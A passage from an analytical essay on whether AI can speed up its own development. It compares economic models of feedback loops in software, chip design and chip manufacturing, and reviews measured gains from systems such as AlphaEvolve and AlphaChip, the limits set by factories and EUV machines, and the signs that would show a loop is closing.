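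These calculations use the underlying model far outside its original setting. Economists developed it for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, and it puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill note that, taken literally, it would let an infinite number of researchers make infinite progress in five minutes. The data are also incomplete, because counts of papers on language models miss useful ideas from other fields. If research effort in those fields had grown more slowly, r would be higher.

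### Is the feedback strong enough today?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. By this they mean that AI capabilities would grow faster and faster without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens if

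return to research × research gain per point of capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that every 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes the last factor 6.5. The middle factor must therefore be larger than

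1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15

In other words, each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If they gained all of this over those 16 points, the gain per point was

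ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 9%

To reach the threshold, they would have needed to become about ten times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high as well. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a twofold gain works out to only 4% per point.

The threshold is as uncertain as the gains. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guessed in its review, and research inputs still triple, the return to research roughly doubles. The threshold then falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists, in a note published by METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a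 substantial acceleration. The gain per point has also probably been rising, so an average over the past 18 months may understate what the newest models add.

Progress could also speed up for a while, then slow when AI runs out of the kinds of improvement it is good at. As with Amdahl's law, the part that AI can't improve sets the limit. If two processes each use half the compute of a training run, making one of them 100 times as efficient does not quite double overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already keeps chips busy half the time can become at most twice as fast.

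*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that such agents have so far picked mostly the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, to gain another 1%. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, which would pay for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. The models made only small contributions. The test was hard because most of the easy improvements had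 already been made, but leading developers' own training code is probably well optimised too.

### Three feedback loops

AI can also add to computing power itself, by helping to design better chips or to build more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops, which differ mainly in how long AI has to wait for the benefit of its own work:

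| What AI improves | Main delay | Approximate delay | Rounds in five years | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | 3 months | 20 | About 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip designs | Making enough of the new chips | 1 year | 5 | About 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Number of chips | Building new factories | 2 to 3 years | About 2 | About 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

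The chances and possible gains are the researchers' rough estimates, and the chances leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Software could start to accelerate first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have all the data they need to automate it. But the slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating once AI and robots do all the work. Historically, each doubling of research spending on hardware has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots could build about twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots would add to that.

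The chip-design loop doesn't need new factories. Suppose AI designed a chip that did twice as much arithmetic per wafer. Existing factories made about 26 million H100e in the year to September 2026, so with the new design they could make about 52 million H100e a year. At that rate, they would match the 42 million H100e already sold in about ten months. The full delay would be longer, because an advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory, and engineers must test a new design and often correct it before mass production.

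Davidson had already modelled software and hardware together in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could automate all of them. In his framework,

takeoff time = gap in effective compute ÷ speed at which developers cross it

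with both quantities on a logarithmic scale. His central guess for the gap was 10,000-fold. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, crossing it takes

ln(10,000) ÷ ln(13.5) ≈ 3.5 years

In the full model, the speed changes as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms and chips, and as investors spend more because AI has become more useful. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, with a 25% chance of less than one. The estimate depends on a guess about the size of the gap, for which there was little direct evidence. At the same constant speed, a 100-fold gap would take about 21 months to cross, and a millionfold gap would take more than five years.

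Several weak feedback loops can also combine into a strong one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include a loop in which the money AI earns pays for further research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. They find that tasks AI can't do would not prevent this if the number of automated tasks rises fast enough. That condition is hard to meet, especially for factory and construction work.

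### Cases of AI improving chips and code

The measured gains from AI-designed chips and code have mostly been small. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, writes many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best ones. It made one of the main calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which, as Whitfill and Wu note, reduced total training time by 1%. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of normal progress. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also simplified a circuit for a future TPU.

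Nvidia reported in 2022 that it had trained an AI system to design adders, the small circuits that add numbers. The best were 25% smaller than those produced by standard design software and just as fast. Nvidia used nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits in the generation of chips that includes the H100. These circuits take up only a small part of the chip, so the reduction in its total size was far less than 25%.

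Google's AlphaChip is the best-known case and the most disputed. It places the large blocks of a chip, a task that can take engineers weeks or months. In *Nature* in 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in under six hours. A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older algorithms and commercial software often did better. The chip designer Igor Markov argued that the original paper had left out important details and made unfair comparisons. Google replied that the San Diego team had skipped the stage in which AlphaChip learns from earlier chips and had used far less compute than Google had. *Nature* published an addendum in 2024 but did not retract the paper.

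Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of TPU, which is reasonable evidence that its engineers find it useful, though it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. For the sixth-generation TPU, Google reported that AlphaChip's layouts used 6.2% less wire than its experts' layouts. Even if this made the chip 6.2% more cost-effective, which is unlikely, the gain would equal less than three months of the usual improvement in price-performance.

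These systems each improved one narrow step, but general AI agents can now work on many steps of a design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report from Anthropic that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because AI tends to write longer programs and much of the code may add little.

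So far, AI has increased the supply of chips mainly by earning money that pays for more of them, and far less by designing circuits.

### Why factories are the slowest part

A chip factory takes two to three years to build, so an AI system that improves factories in 2027 would have little effect on the number of chips before 2029. Companies can build many factories at once, but they can't use the lessons from a finished factory in the ones already half built.

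Robots would shorten only some of the work. Suppose a factory takes 18 months to construct and another 12 to install and adjust the machines. Robots that built three times as fast would cut the total from 30 months to 18. To cut it much further, they would also have to install the machines and find the causes of defects, which takes even experienced engineers months of trial production.

Even if companies could build a factory in a week, the supply of EUV machines would limit them. To increase that supply, robots would have to help ASML's suppliers make mirrors, lasers and thousands of other precise parts. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate chip production last because it involves physical work at every step from mining to final assembly. AI could help sooner by getting more wafers out of each existing machine, since better software can reduce idle time and defects.

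Machines account for roughly three quarters of the cost of an advanced chip factory, so halving the cost of everything else, including construction, would lower the total by only about an eighth. Cheaper construction might help mainly by making chipmakers less cautious, because a company that loses less money on a half-empty factory has more reason to build before it is sure of demand. Cheaper data centres would help more once growth in spending slows, because developers could put more of their budgets into chips.

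### Signs that a loop is closing

The expected slowdown in chip supply after 2027 will help test the software loop. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at the same rate while compute for experiments grows more slowly, chips were not the main limit. If it improves faster, AI researchers are probably making up for the missing hardware. If it also slows, that would support the sceptics, though developers might also have run out of easy ideas.

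Developers could provide better evidence much sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that they publish how quickly their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. There are no public data on what they spend to run AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports, because a developer could automate most of its research without outsiders noticing.

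Experiments could measure the elasticity directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers can replace large experiments with small ones. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both would be much cheaper. Their answers would be subjective, but more informative than self-reported productivity, which doesn't separate the effects of staff and compute.

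One sign that AI is speeding up chip design would be computing power per dollar rising much faster than the usual 30% a year, especially if the manufacturing process stays the same. The faster rise would have to last several years, because computing power per dollar improves unevenly.

The factory loop should be the easiest to see from outside. If AI were speeding up chip production, new fabs would start production in well under two years, chipmakers would get many more wafers from each EUV machine, and ASML's output would grow faster than the 30% a year it plans. If yearly output of computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold or more after 2027, despite the limits on machines and factories, AI may have begun to speed up the making of its own hardware.
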